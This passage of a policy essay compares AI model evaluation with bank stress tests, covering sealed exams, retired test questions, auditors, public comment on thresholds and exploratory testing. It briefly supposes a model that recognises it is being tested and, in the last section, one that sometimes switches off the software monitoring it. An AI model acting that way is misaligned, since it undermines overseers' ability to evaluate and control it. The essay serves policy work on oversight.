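Suppose a company expects to gain $10 million from using Lab A's model, with a variability of $8 million. With a risk aversion of 1, the company values the investment at $2 million. If it concludes from better information that the variability is only $4 million, the value rises to $6 million. A developer with a safe product therefore has a commercial reason to disclose more.

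The formula counts the buyer's returns and leaves out harm to other people unless someone adds it. Most victims of an engineered epidemic would never have bought the model, so commercial pressure can't replace a legal duty to disclose.

A fixed format could become outdated as tests change, so Mehta would review it at least once a year. Small developers would object to the paperwork unless the rules exempted them. Large developers would object to reporting abandoned trials, since early versions of a test often have faults, but they could report those trials and explain what went wrong.

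### Freezing the model before revealing the test

Cruz and Aji propose a test modelled on the International Mathematical Olympiad. The organisers publish the rules in advance but keep the questions in a sealed file. They also publish the file's hash, a short code calculated from its contents, which outsiders can use to check that nobody has altered the file. Developers commit to a final version of each model before seeing the questions. The organisers then run every model under the same conditions and release the questions and marking code afterwards. *Benchmarking is Broken* (2025) proposes a similar supervised exam.

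Like the Fed's September balance sheet date, the freeze prevents last-minute preparation but still lets developers prepare for the kind of test they expect. It also doesn't stop a model from recognising that it is being tested.

A single surprise exam is better for testing how a model behaves than for testing its dangerous abilities. An attacker can spend months finding prompts that draw out a model's full abilities. If Lab A's model scores 40% at the first attempt and 65% after experts have worked with it for a week, the higher score is a better guide to the danger. Evaluators should therefore freeze the model and keep looking for ways to raise its score.

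Lab A can also change its model much faster than Bank A can change its loans. If the model passes in March and Lab A releases an updated version in April, the March result may not apply to the new version. A regulator would have to tie each result to one version and require another test after any material change.

Developers would object to the delay and to putting a valuable model on someone else's computers, where a thief might copy it. But if evaluators send their questions to Lab A's computers instead, Lab A can record the questions.

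### Releasing retired tests

Outsiders can't find faulty questions in a test that stays secret forever. Cruz and Aji describe a public set of school maths problems that researchers cleaned up. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Llama 405B had made the same number of errors on the original set, but Llama made eight times as many as Claude on the corrected version.

Cruz and Aji would release all the questions after scoring. *Revisiting the Task of Building Damage Assessment by Satellite Imaging* (2026) describes their method as suitable for comparing software that identifies damaged buildings. It presents the contamination of later models as a deliberate trade-off for letting outsiders audit the test. Esposito and Zhang would instead keep questions in a protected pool, because good replacements are scarce.

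A compromise would be to release a random sample of 20 questions from Lab A's 200-question exam. If 13 of the 200 were faulty, the share researchers estimated for MMLU, the sample would include at least one faulty question about 76% of the time. Critics could then call for an independent check of the other 180 questions, which would remain secret.

Replacing a test also makes it harder to compare models over time. Suppose last year's model produced a 15-point gain on the old planning exercise and this year's produces a 20-point gain on a new one. Evaluators could run last year's model on the new exercise too. If last year's model produces an 18-point gain there, only 2 of the 5 extra points come from the better model. The drawback is the cost of a second trial.

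*EnigmaForge* (2026) lists methods that rely less on keeping a fixed set of questions secret. Evaluators can publish new questions every month, use cryptographic proofs that let outsiders verify private answers, or have a program generate new puzzles. The last method works well for puzzles with one provable solution but would be much harder to use for a realistic exercise in obtaining a pathogen. Security agencies would probably object to releasing such an exercise even after evaluators retired it, and companies that sell test questions would object to giving them away.

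### Giving evaluators the full version

*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) calls for independent auditors to assess developers and verify their safety claims, using secure access to non-public information. An auditor could read the 20 harmful answers that got past Lab A's safeguards and judge whether Lab A's summary was fair, without showing the answers to potential attackers.

The public would then have to trust the auditor. Before 2008, the banks that created mortgage securities paid credit rating agencies to rate them, and the agencies often advised the banks on how to design the securities to get high ratings. Many of those ratings proved far too generous. An AI auditor that relied on Lab A for its income, or coached it on how to pass, could also be tempted to judge it too generously.

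The Institute for Security and Technology points out that there are only about five frontier developers, so government assessors might be faster and more independent than a new industry of private ones. They would still need enough staff to finish before the deadline. If they missed it, they should say so publicly, so that nobody mistakes an expired deadline for a pass.

Mehta warns that a government agency could also use its access to safety reports for surveillance or to punish companies that had fallen out of political favour. Proposed protections include limiting by law how the agency uses the reports and having its powers expire unless legislators renew them.

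Developers would object to sharing trade secrets, and campaigners would object to conclusions they couldn't check. An auditor could address some of the campaigners' concerns by publishing its fee, how much access it had, and whether it thought the developer's public summary was accurate.

### Inviting comment on thresholds but not questions

A regulator could let the public comment on its thresholds while keeping the test questions secret. Whether a 30-point gain is too dangerous depends partly on how much risk people are willing to accept, and Lab A's scientists have no special authority to decide that. Publishing the threshold doesn't reveal any answers, but it does give developers a target, so Mehta would adjust thresholds over time to make it harder to aim just below them.

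The Fed's experience is a reason to limit what the public comments on. Barr opposed taking comments on the Fed's models because he expected the stress test to stagnate. The Fed proposed taking comments only on material model changes, but the banks, in SIFMA's *Joint Trades Letter Stress Test NPR* (2026), asked it to take comments on every change. If AI developers won a similar right over test questions, evaluators would have to reveal each new question before using it. Evaluators would also need permission to tighten a threshold immediately in an emergency and take comments later.

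Developers would object that they can't challenge a faulty question without seeing it. An evaluator could let them appeal privately after the test and then retire any question it showed them. Since developers would probably send most of the comments, the regulator could also pay independent experts to look for thresholds that are too lenient.

### Separating exploratory tests from legal duties

Barr wants the Fed to keep running stress tests without using them to set capital. The Systemic Risk Centre (2026), a research centre in London, also recommends that bank supervisors use exploratory scenarios more often.

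AI regulators could use a small set of formal tests, with published procedures and thresholds, to decide when a developer must add safeguards, and run exploratory tests alongside them. If a model did something odd in a simulated computer network during an exploratory test, evaluators could spend the next week investigating it instead of finishing a fixed list of tasks. They could change their exploratory methods without notice and publish only general findings. Developers would have less reason to game the exploratory tests and might be more open with the people running them.

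The drawback is that evaluators may find something alarming that nobody has to act on. Suppose Lab A's model passes every formal test, but in an exploratory test it sometimes switches off the software that monitors it. If Lab A can ignore this, safety campaigners will reasonably ask what the test was for. Mehta's proposal would tighten controls at once when a model crosses a danger threshold set in advance, but it might not cover an unanticipated problem. In that case, a regulator could give Lab A 30 days to respond publicly, then decide whether to add a formal test. Developers would object that this turns exploratory tests back into formal ones, and they would be right if every surprising result led to a new legal duty.
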